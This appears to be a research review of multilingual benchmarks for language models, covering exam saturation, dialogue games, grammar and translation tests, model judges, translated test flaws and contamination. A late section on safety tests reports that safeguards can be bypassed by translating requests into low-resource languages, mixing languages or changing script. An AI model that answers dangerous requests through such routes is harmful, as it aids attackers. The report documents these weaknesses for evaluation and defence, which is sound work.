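MMLU scores may have little room to rise above 95%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or wording that makes more than one option correct. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on some of these questions. A faithful translation will keep the errors, whatever the language.

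This ceiling makes the gap in points look smaller and can also hide a difference in error rates. In an invented example, a model gets 95% right in English and 93.6% in Yoruba, a relative score of 98.5%, so it appears to make about 1.3 times as many errors in Yoruba. But if faulty questions cause 4 of the errors per 100 questions in each language, the model makes 1 real error in English and 2.4 in Yoruba, or 2.4 times as many. The last few points of a saturated exam therefore deserve attention.

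OpenAI's results suggest that MMMLU had stopped distinguishing between the company's models by the end of 2025. *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, up from 31.0% for GPT-5.1. It scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, up from 17.6%. Its MMMLU score rose by only 0.1 points. The model's knowledge of other languages may not have improved, or the exam may have been too easy to show any improvement.

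Harder questions can reveal a wider gap between English and other languages. Early in 2025, Sonnet 3.7 kept 89% of its English score in Swahili on MMLU, while the best models in the first version of MMLU-ProX, a harder exam, kept less than 60%. The models differed, and Sonnet 3.7 reasoned at length before answering, so the exam doesn't explain the whole difference. Testing the models of late 2026 on MMLU-ProX would show how close to parity they remain on harder questions.

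Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. MMLU has been public since 2020, Global-MMLU and MILU came out in 2024, and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026. A model that has memorised an English question and its answer can answer the Yoruba version just by recognising the question. Developers try to filter out test questions, but translations are harder to catch than exact copies. Memorisation in English would make both scores less informative, but it wouldn't always narrow the gap, because it would raise the English score too.

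### What a multiple-choice answer requires

To answer 14,000 exam questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English, a model must understand written Yoruba and connect it to knowledge it probably learned mostly from other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't do this even with school science, where its Yoruba score was close to chance.

However, the exam requires less understanding than an open question would. A model that follows only half of a question may still rule out two of the four options, which gives it an even chance of picking the right one. In mathematics and chemistry, the numbers and formulas look the same in every language and may be enough to solve the problem. MMLU-ProX has ten options per question, which makes elimination less useful, but a model may still solve some problems from the formulas alone.

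The model also doesn't have to write in the language. It can read a question in Yoruba, reason in English and return a single letter. This is similar to translate-test, except that the model does the translating itself. Someone who wants help with a medical question needs an explanation in clear, natural Yoruba just as much as a correct answer, and the exam can't measure that. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 system card that "output quality varies by language", but gives no scores for it.

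The exam also takes place under favourable conditions. The questions are carefully edited and in the language's usual script, which is how Anthropic advises customers to write for the best results. But many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, and few would run a model at maximum effort for an ordinary question, since it takes longer and costs more. If longer reasoning helps most in languages that a model handles less well, the gap in everyday use is larger than the November table shows.

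## Writing, conversation and grammar: tests beyond multiple choice

The strongest models of late 2026 do almost as well on translated exams as on English ones, but people mostly use models to write, hold a conversation or correct a text. These tasks are harder to score because there is usually no answer key. Some researchers choose tasks that a program can check, and others use a second model to judge the answers.

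BenchMAX (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 17 languages on six capabilities, including following instructions, reasoning and writing code. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Equality has a Price* that it tests each capability separately, so the scores can't show how a model combines them. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) point out in *M-GATE* that skills like coding also depend little on any particular language. Both groups built tests that depend more on language.

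### Dialogue games in 30 languages

Hakimov and colleagues had nine models play 14 conversation games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. Each model played with copies of itself. In Taboo, for example, one copy describes a word without using certain related words, and another has to guess it. In another game, two copies negotiate how to divide a set of items.

A program runs the games and checks that the players follow the rules. The final score is the share of games a model completes, multiplied by its average score in those games. A model that completes 90% of its games and averages 80% in them would score 72.

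| Model | English | Average of the other 29 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 88.7 | 74.1 (Romanian) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 78.7 | 69.1 (Arabic) |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 40.5 (Irish) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 58.3 | 37.8 (Irish) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 52.5 | 30.4 (Irish) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 50.3 | 16.9 (Irish) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 46.6 | 32.4 (Irish) |
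| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 12.3 (Maltese) |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 15.8 | 2.3 (Maltese) |

The average gap to English was about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.8, the two commercial models. English was the best language only for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5.4 scored higher in eight other languages than in English, including Italian, Finnish and Maltese, though some of these leads were well under a point and each model played only once in each language.

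The other seven models have open weights. Gemma's average gap was only 0.3 points, but its Irish score was a third of its English score. Bad translations of the games can't explain the low Irish scores, because GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 with the same files.

But translation may explain some of the odder results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower in Spanish (70.0) than in Irish (76.3) or Maltese (75.6), which is unlikely to reflect its ability in Spanish. Language models translated the instructions and the rules for reading the players' answers, and native speakers checked only six languages, which didn't include Spanish or Romanian. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that a few games failed almost completely in some languages because the program couldn't read the answers.

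### Two tests that English doesn't win

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (February 2026) compared three models with native speakers of 12 languages on 40 short scenarios, each followed by a yes-or-no question. One scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists translated the scenarios into their native languages. Each model went through the set 40 times, to match the 40 people tested in each language. The table gives estimated accuracy in percent for seven of the languages.

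| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much better in Spanish and Italian than in English. GPT-4o also did better in Catalan than in English, even though Catalan has far less text. The paper's summary says that several Romance languages "systematically" outperformed English, but this is too strong, because Grok-3 showed no significant difference between English and its other top languages.

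The scenarios seem to have been about equally hard for people in every language. Native speakers scored between 94% and 98%, and they did best in Japanese, where the models were close to guessing. But the scenarios all follow the same sentence pattern, and running them 40 times doesn't add new ones. The models are also fairly old. The study is good evidence that a model can do worse in English than in Spanish, but not that it usually does.

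ONERULER, by Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), tests how well models handle long texts in 26 languages. The researchers hid sentences such as "The special magic number for 'book' is: 12345" in a book and asked models for the number. United Nations University's *How Far Can AI Read?* summarises the results for six models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. English ranked sixth and Chinese fourth from the bottom.

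Some of Polish's lead may come from the text used, since each language had its own book. The instructions told models to answer "none" if the text contained no such number, and Chinese scored low because models often gave that answer when the number was there. The same instruction lowered accuracy in English by 32% on the simplest task with the longest texts.

With an English book, switching the instructions from English to Korean also cut accuracy, from 91% to 71%.

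Models still did badly in languages with little text. Hindi, Swahili, Tamil and Sesotho were in the bottom six. The gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% with passages of 8,000 tokens to 34% with passages of 128,000. A test with only short passages would have missed much of this gap.

### Noticing grammatical errors

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, tested whether 53 models can detect grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error, and the model only has to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect. Outside English, the sentences depend on rules that English doesn't have. For instance, a Finnish sentence about going to Thailand uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

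The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing:

*(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))*

*TP* is the number of errors caught, *FN* the number missed, *TN* the number of correct sentences accepted, and *FP* the number wrongly flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.36. It caught 78% of the errors but accepted only 58% of the correct sentences. Claude Fable 5 was the only other model above 0.3, and 29 of the 53 models did no better than guessing.

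These results make the models look worse than they are, because the linguists kept a sentence only if at least two of five older or cheaper models got it wrong, and Burkert and colleagues then picked the hardest ones. They also tested some of the models on sentences from the same linguists that hadn't gone through this selection, and those models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest. So models can detect ordinary errors quite well but share some weaknesses. Many of the hard sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make, and no group of native speakers took the test, so it isn't clear how much better people would do.

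The task can't measure the gap between English and other languages, because each language has its own sentences, chosen to be as hard as possible. On average, the models caught 44% of the errors and accepted 54% of the correct sentences, which suggests that a model used as a proofreader is more likely to miss an error than to flag a correct sentence.

### How a model judges free text

A program can check a yes-or-no answer or a number, but not whether an explanation is clear and correct. For free text, researchers increasingly use another language model as a judge. It usually works like this:

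1. The tester gives the judge the question, the answer, and a description of what each score means, sometimes with a model answer for comparison.
2. The judge returns a score, for example from 1 to 5, often with a short reason.
3. A program averages the scores over all the questions. If there are several judges, it combines their verdicts.

The judge may also compare two answers and pick the better one. This works fairly well in English. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. They also found that judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

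It's less clear how well judges work in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference scores in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight papers had no check, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages. The review also cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages. Consistency averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and was particularly low for low-resource languages.

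*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested LLM judges in English, Spanish and Basque. GPT-5.2's scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. However, the human scores were for the English answers, which the researchers machine-translated into the other two languages without rescoring them. A judge that correctly marked down a bad translation would therefore appear less reliable.

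In a second dataset, GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score. GPT-5.2's correlation with the intended scores was 0.84 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.70 in Basque. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell from 0.68 in English to 0.39 in Basque. Latxa 8B, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached 0.81 in Basque after further training as a judge. A small model adapted to a language and trained as a judge can therefore score answers in that language more accurately than a larger general model.

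If a judge's errors are random, they mostly cancel out in the average and create little gap between languages. A judge that scores Basque too low would make the gap to English look too large, and one that scores it too high would hide the gap. The evidence so far suggests that scores are too high. In another study in the review, Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when the raters disagreed with each other, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

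### Translating into a language and back

Burkert and colleagues avoid this problem in their second task by having the judges read only English. A model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, translates the result back. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge how much of the original meaning remains. The task uses the same 100 sentences for all 29 languages, so the scores are comparable.

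The main results use the 50 hardest sentences, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over all models, Portuguese scored 0.89 and German 0.88, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The models had most trouble with implied meaning and with keeping track of who did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" may become "the concerns were dismissed".

Newer models do much better in languages with few resources. From the oldest to the newest models, the trend for the ten languages with the fewest resources rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The trend for the nine languages with the most resources, excluding English, rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because scores were already high.

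The judges are unlikely to have caused the gap. Three linguists scored 300 of the English pairs, and their averages correlated with the judges' averages at 0.78, with little difference between high- and low-resource languages. The linguists scored sentences that had passed through a high-resource language 0.29 points out of 5 higher than the judges did, but gave the same scores as the judges, on average, for low-resource languages. Human scoring would therefore probably have made the gap a little larger.

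A greater worry is that the same model translates in both directions. If it uses a wrong Fijian word and then translates that word back into the original one, the error doesn't lower its score. The scores may therefore overstate the quality of a model's Fijian.

### Open questions in ten languages

The 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a competition in which models of under 10 billion parameters answered questions and summarised documents. The test had 12,775 prompts in 24 languages. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes one entry, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to answer open-ended questions in ten languages. In the official evaluation, three language models voted on whether each answer met the requirements. Sant's team also ran its own evaluation with Gemma 4 as the judge, on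 the same 100 prompts in each language.

| Language | Official score (%) | Gemma 4's average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 4.35 |
| Portuguese | 86.6 | 4.28 |
| Spanish | 86.0 | 4.42 |
| Italian | 83.4 | 4.27 |
| German | 80.3 | 4.04 |
| Russian | 78.3 | 4.12 |
| Turkish | 65.9 | 3.59 |
| Czech | 61.5 | 3.53 |
| Slovak | 55.1 | 3.26 |
| Finnish | 47.8 | 2.90 |

The official gap to English averages about 20 points. Both evaluations put the same four languages at the bottom in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on one judge, although all the judges could share a bias. Some of the gap is specific to this system, which came second of seven teams in English but sixth in Finnish, behind teams working under the same size limit. As judged by Gemma 4, the extra training improved answers to open questions in nine of the ten languages but made answers based on a supplied passage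 clearly worse.

### Long conversations in Arabic, German and Korean

MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over a long conversation. *The Origin of Multilingual Performance Gap* (2026), by the company LILT, reports results on a version that LILT translated into Arabic, German and Korean. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 51% to 54% in English and did worse overall in the other languages. In conversations of six to ten turns, GPT-5.2 scored 54.8% in English and 40.9% in both Arabic and Korean.

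Translation caused some of the failures. Korean uses the same word for "nephew" and "niece", for example, so a model can lose track of which one the user means. Bilingual experts corrected such problems, which LILT says account for 11% to 26% of the drop, depending on the language. LILT attributes 72% to 87% to the models, but that share is what remained after the experts had accounted for translation and features of the language, so it could include other causes, such as inconsistent grading. LILT doesn't say whether people or a model graded the answers. The company also sells training data to fix the weaknesses it describes.

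The differences between types of task are probably too small to interpret. For example, German beat English by 53.7% to 46.3% at keeping track of different versions of a text. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 41 conversations, in which German would have won three more than English.

### Kazakh and Mongolian

In March 2026, Beibitkhan reported in *Left Behind* that models scored 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Eight models answered 50 questions in each language, including some about Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness, using a sheet of acceptable answers.

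| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Aya Expanse accounts for more than half of the overall gap. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and those answers scored zero for fluency. Without Aya Expanse, the average gap is about 6 points in Kazakh and 8 in Mongolian. For the first group, which includes the strongest models, the gap is 4 and 5 points, respectively.

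Beibitkhan also asked the models to translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian, but slightly lowered the first group's scores.

Claude's grading can't explain Aya Expanse's collapse, since that model's answers lacked letters that Kazakh uses and Kyrgyz doesn't. But it could explain a gap of 4 points, or a quarter of a point out of six per answer. The paper doesn't report how often Claude's grades matched those of a person who speaks Kazakh or Mongolian. Answers averaged 128 words in Kazakh and 237 in English. Kazakh needs fewer words to say the same thing, so if Claude favours long answers, it could have marked the Kazakh ones down unfairly. If Claude was instead too lenient in Kazakh, as GPT-4 was in other low-resource languages, the real gap is larger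 than 4 points.

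## Which languages are tested, and how the tests distort the gap

A model may score lower in Telugu than in English because it handles Telugu worse, or because the Telugu test is harder or badly translated. Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India audited how 51 recent multilingual benchmarks were built. These benchmarks contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. In the October 2026 version of the audit, they count each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% use text translated from English, 36% use text originally written in the language, and 8% are partial adaptations.

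Most datasets are original, but the translated ones cover more languages, so the share of translated tests depends on how they are counted. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, went through 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% of the tests used no translation. This figure and the one from Uppadhyay and colleagues can both be right, because Wu and colleagues count a test translated into forty languages once, while Uppadhyay and colleagues count it forty times. Even in the audit, only 35% of the datasets are translations.

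### Many languages, few tests for each

The audit's October text gives the share of languages that appear in only one dataset as both 36% and 48 of 219, which is 22%. In the April 2026 version by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 82 languages (37%) appear in only one benchmark, and 48 (22%) appear in only one dataset. The first count can be larger because a language that appears in only one benchmark may appear in several of that benchmark's datasets. The October text seems to have merged the two counts.

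| Region | Languages | Dataset-language pairs | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 15 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 9 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 7 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 2 |

Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and the benchmarks cover two of them.

Researchers also test different tasks in different languages. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 in Joshi and colleagues' three lowest classes typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest class, the Left-Behinds, translation makes up 29% of the dataset-language pairs and sentiment or other classification 25%. Coding and following instructions make up about 1% each. A small gap on tests like these is weak evidence that a model could hold a conversation in the language.

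### How to choose a diverse set of languages

Researchers can't test thousands of languages, so they need a sample that represents the rest. Linguists draw such samples in several ways. A variety sample includes as many different structures as possible, even rare ones. A probability sample avoids languages that resemble each other because they are related or spoken near each other. A convenience sample uses whatever languages have data. Ploeger and colleagues suspect that data availability usually determined which languages were used in papers claiming typological diversity.

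Besides the average structural distance between languages, they suggest measuring how many grammatical options a sample covers. They use Grambank, a database of grammatical features such as whether a language has definite or specific articles. A sample covers that feature only if it includes languages both with and without such articles. On average, the papers' samples covered about 73% of the features. Coverage rises with the number of languages up to about forty and then levels off. Adding languages doesn't necessarily raise the average distance either. MKQA, a question-answering test in 25 languages, has a middling average distance of 0.61, partly because it includes three similar languages, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

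*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) describes a procedure for choosing languages in advance. The researcher looks up the features of every candidate language, calculates the distance between each pair, and uses an algorithm to pick a set of languages that are far apart.

An unbalanced sample of languages can understate the gap between English and other languages. Ploeger and colleagues showed this when they grouped the languages in XTREME-R by whether they mark grammar with prefixes or suffixes. Most are strongly suffixing, and none is strongly prefixing. When they weighted every group equally, 21 of the 25 averages they recalculated went down. mBERT's average fell from 66.5 to 60.2 on XNLI and from 43.3 to 32.0 on Tatoeba.

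However, these corrected averages depend on very few languages. Swahili is the only weakly prefixing language in XNLI, so its share of the average rose from one fifteenth to one third. It also has much less training text than most of the other languages, so its low score may have little to do with prefixes.

### Translated text can make the gap look larger

A model tested on XNLI in Spanish has to handle both a different language and translated text. To separate the two effects, Artetxe and colleagues had Spanish speakers write a test in Spanish, which professional translators then put into English, instead of the usual translation from English. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy after fine-tuning on the original English examples.

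| Test | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, written in English | 90.5 (original) | 85.5 (translation) |
| New test, written in Spanish | 77.5 (translation) | 81.0 (original) |

XLM-R did better in whichever language the items were written in, even though it had learned the task in English. A rough calculation shows how much of the XNLI gap comes from translation. Let *g* be the real gap between English and Spanish, and *t* the loss from reading translated text, assumed to be the same in both directions. XNLI then gives *g + t* = 5.0 and the new test gives *g − t* = −3.5, so *g* is about 0.8 points and *t* about 4.3. Most of the XNLI gap for Spanish would then come from translation. The real gap is probably much larger for Swahili or Urdu.

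The likely cause is specific to inference tests like XNLI, where models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. XNLI's translators translated the premise and the hypothesis separately, so they could translate a shared word in two different ways. In the translated languages, XLM-R labelled only 27.0% of the pairs as entailment, when the true share was a third. Artetxe and colleagues then adjusted the model to use each label as often as it occurred in the test, and its average score rose from 81.0% to 82.4%. The adjustment used information about the test's answers, so it was only a diagnosis.

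The effect was weaker on XQuAD and MLQA, whose translators saw the question together with the text containing the answer. It may also be weaker for prompted models, which don't learn the task from thousands of original English pairs.

Translation could also cause a test to understate the gap that people meet in practice. Translated sentences often keep some English structure and lack the idioms a native writer would use, so a model trained mostly on English might perform better on them than on ordinary text.

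### Errors in the translation and the marking

Wrong translations widen the gap because they lower the score in the other language but not in English. In MGSM, the set of school arithmetic problems, the German version of a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts leaves out the "not". In another question, the English instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar becomes an instruction to round up in German.

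*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, by researchers at Google, reports the effect of correcting such questions and the program that reads the models' answers. That program had assumed English number formats, although French and German writers may write two thousand as 2.000. It also couldn't read Bengali numerals.

| Model | Language | Gap to English before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
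| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | French | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Reading the numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The original results should have looked suspicious, because GPT-5 had scored 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. But the corrections hardly changed the smaller models' gaps in Swahili, so those gaps were mostly real.

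The correction may also have made some difficult questions easier even though their translations were correct. The researchers looked for errors in questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate those questions, and repeated the process until models could solve them.

Translation problems also occur outside arithmetic. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), speakers of 15 languages checked machine translations of exam questions and edited 36.9% of them. Many of the edits may have improved the style without changing the meaning.

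### Exam questions about the United States

Singh and colleagues also asked 200 annotators which MMLU questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and at least three annotators judged each question. By majority vote, 28% required such knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities and only about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that depended on a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the questions that depended on a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States.

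A question about US history is the same in every language, so in a narrow sense it doesn't distort the comparison with English. However, Singh and colleagues found that scores varied slightly more between languages on the culturally specific questions. Among low-resource languages, the standard deviation was 6.8 points on these questions and 6.4 on the rest. The difference may come from the subject matter, since more than half of the culturally specific questions are from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others.

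The larger problem is that the exam leaves out topics that speakers of other languages are likely to ask about. A Yoruba speaker is more likely to ask about Nigerian law than American law, and a model may be less accurate on Nigerian law. If so, the exam understates how much worse the model works for that person than for an American.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on different parts of the test, using the whole annotated sample as the baseline. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culturally neutral questions, compared with 5.7 on the culturally specific ones. They conclude that cultural content distorts rankings, but some of this difference was to be expected. The neutral questions make up 72% of the baseline, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble it. Scores on the culturally specific questions are also noisier, because there are only 792 of them,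 against 2,058 neutral ones. Their advice to report the two groups separately is still sensible.

### Different questions in each language

Tests written separately in each language avoid translation, but one language's test may be harder than another's. This can make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is. On TyDi QA, a difference in difficulty may explain why XLM-R did better in Indonesian than in English.

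Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish test shows how large the effect can be. It imitates XNLI, with the same task and number of items, but its premises come from Spanish websites, including an economics forum and a celebrity magazine. XLM-R scored 90.5% on XNLI's original English items and 81.0% on the new test's original Spanish items, a gap of 9.5 points. But it scored only 77.5% on English translations of the Spanish items, so those items were hard in English too. By the estimate above, the model's weaker Spanish accounts for less than one of the 9.5 points.

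### Test questions in the training data

A model may remember a test's answers if it saw the questions during training, a problem called contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for contamination on nine datasets. They had another model paraphrase each question nine times, then compared the tested model's results on the original and the paraphrases. A model that does clearly better on the original wording has probably seen it before. They flagged likely contamination in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X and 45.5% for MGSM, but only 1.7% for Global-MMLU and none for MILU.

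The method flags a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so a few false alarms are normal and a rate of 1.7% is not evidence of contamination. That rate doesn't rule out contamination either. On Flores, a translation test, this method flagged 1.2% of combinations, while earlier studies using other methods had flagged all seven models they examined.

Contamination can also pass through translation. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on translated copies of English tests, then tested them in English. Scores on MMLU rose by 5–10%, and the effect was stronger when the copies were in European languages such as French than in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that checks in English alone can miss this contamination.

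Memorised answers can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how well the memory carries over from English. A second check by Uppadhyay and colleagues gives some evidence that models remember the English wording best, which would make the gap look too large. Models had to pick the original wording of a test item from a set that included altered copies, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On MGSM they succeeded 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% in other languages. The lower figure may partly reflect a weaker check, because the program that altered the wording worked less well in languages with little text, and the copies were sometimes too similar to the original to tell apart.

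Developers rarely report testing their models for contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026 and found that developers had reported any such test for only three.

### Whether the scores match what people prefer

Wu and colleagues compared the ranking of 30 models on several tests with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They did this separately in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

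| Test | Chinese | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 0.68 | Chinese only |
| Global-MMLU | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| XNLI | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| XQuAD | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.30 |

The subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as the origin of its questions. MGSM and a version of ARC produced by Google Translate are both translations, yet they matched Chinese voters better than CMMLU, which uses real Chinese exam questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English tests is not enough, because CMMLU matched the voters better than either translation of MMLU. But this compares one local exam with one translated exam in one language.

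Human votes aren't a perfect standard either. In a sample of requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, writing tasks were the most common kind in all six languages studied, at 30–45%, and people may vote for a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. A high correlation with votes shows only that a test ranks models correctly within a language, not that it measures the gap to English correctly.

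### The case for translated tests

Despite these faults, a translated test, unlike a local exam, gives every language the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from one language's questions covering harder material. The researchers who found the errors in MGSM still consider it well suited to comparing languages, because a model has to carry out the same reasoning steps in each one. Translation also costs less than finding people in every country who can write good questions, and languages with few specialists in this field might otherwise have no test.

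Careful design can remove some of the faults. Artetxe and colleagues recommend translating whole documents instead of separate sentences, or writing the questions in a language other than English and translating them into English and the other test languages. A test could also take half its items from each of two languages and translate each half into the other language. Both languages would then have equal amounts of original and translated text, and the drop in scores caused by translation would roughly cancel out, as in the calculation for Spanish. These changes don't make American exam questions more useful to a Yoruba speaker, so measuring how well a model serves people also requires local tests.

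### Safety tests are mostly in English

Safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, among other things. Developers do most refusal training in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. Uppadhyay and colleagues say that their 51 benchmarks contain only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language. The percentages in their chart imply about 100, of which about 25 belong to the ten best-resourced languages. By either count, languages with little available text have almost no safety tests. Only four of the 23 model releases reported safety tests in several languages: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

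Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages and concentrate on harms such as hate speech, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Tests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. The Forum notes that attackers can get around a model's safeguards by translating a request into a language with little available text, mixing languages in one prompt, or writing a language in another script.

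The brief also describes joint tests by government bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found the safeguards weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), especially outside English. When a model judged the answers, its verdicts differed noticeably from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

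Translating more English prompts wouldn't be enough, because what counts as dangerous help can depend on local rules, such as those on buying biological materials. A good test needs someone who knows both the language and the weapons or software in question, and such people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because it isn't clear whether failures outside English come from the model or from the filters around it.

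At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, one of which is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The participants include global companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as clear but note that it is nonbinding. Its stated aim is to make AI systems effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). A company could work towards that aim with exams and customer-service tests while testing for weapons risks only in English.

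## How closely scores follow the amount of training text

Models usually score higher in languages with more training text. Many researchers have measured this relationship, and their correlations range from 0.14 to above 0.9. The correlation depends partly on the task and the model, but also on how the researcher measured corpus size, which languages they chose, and whether they took a logarithm.

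### How unevenly text is spread

| Language | Wikipedia articles, December 2019 | XLM-R's corpus (GiB) | The same corpus, rebuilt (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,980,000 | 300.8 | 731.6 |
| German | 2,370,000 | 66.6 | 99.0 |
| Russian | 1,580,000 | 278.0 | 253.3 |
| Turkish | 340,000 | 20.9 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 130,000 | 71.7 | 33.0 |
| Telugu | 70,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
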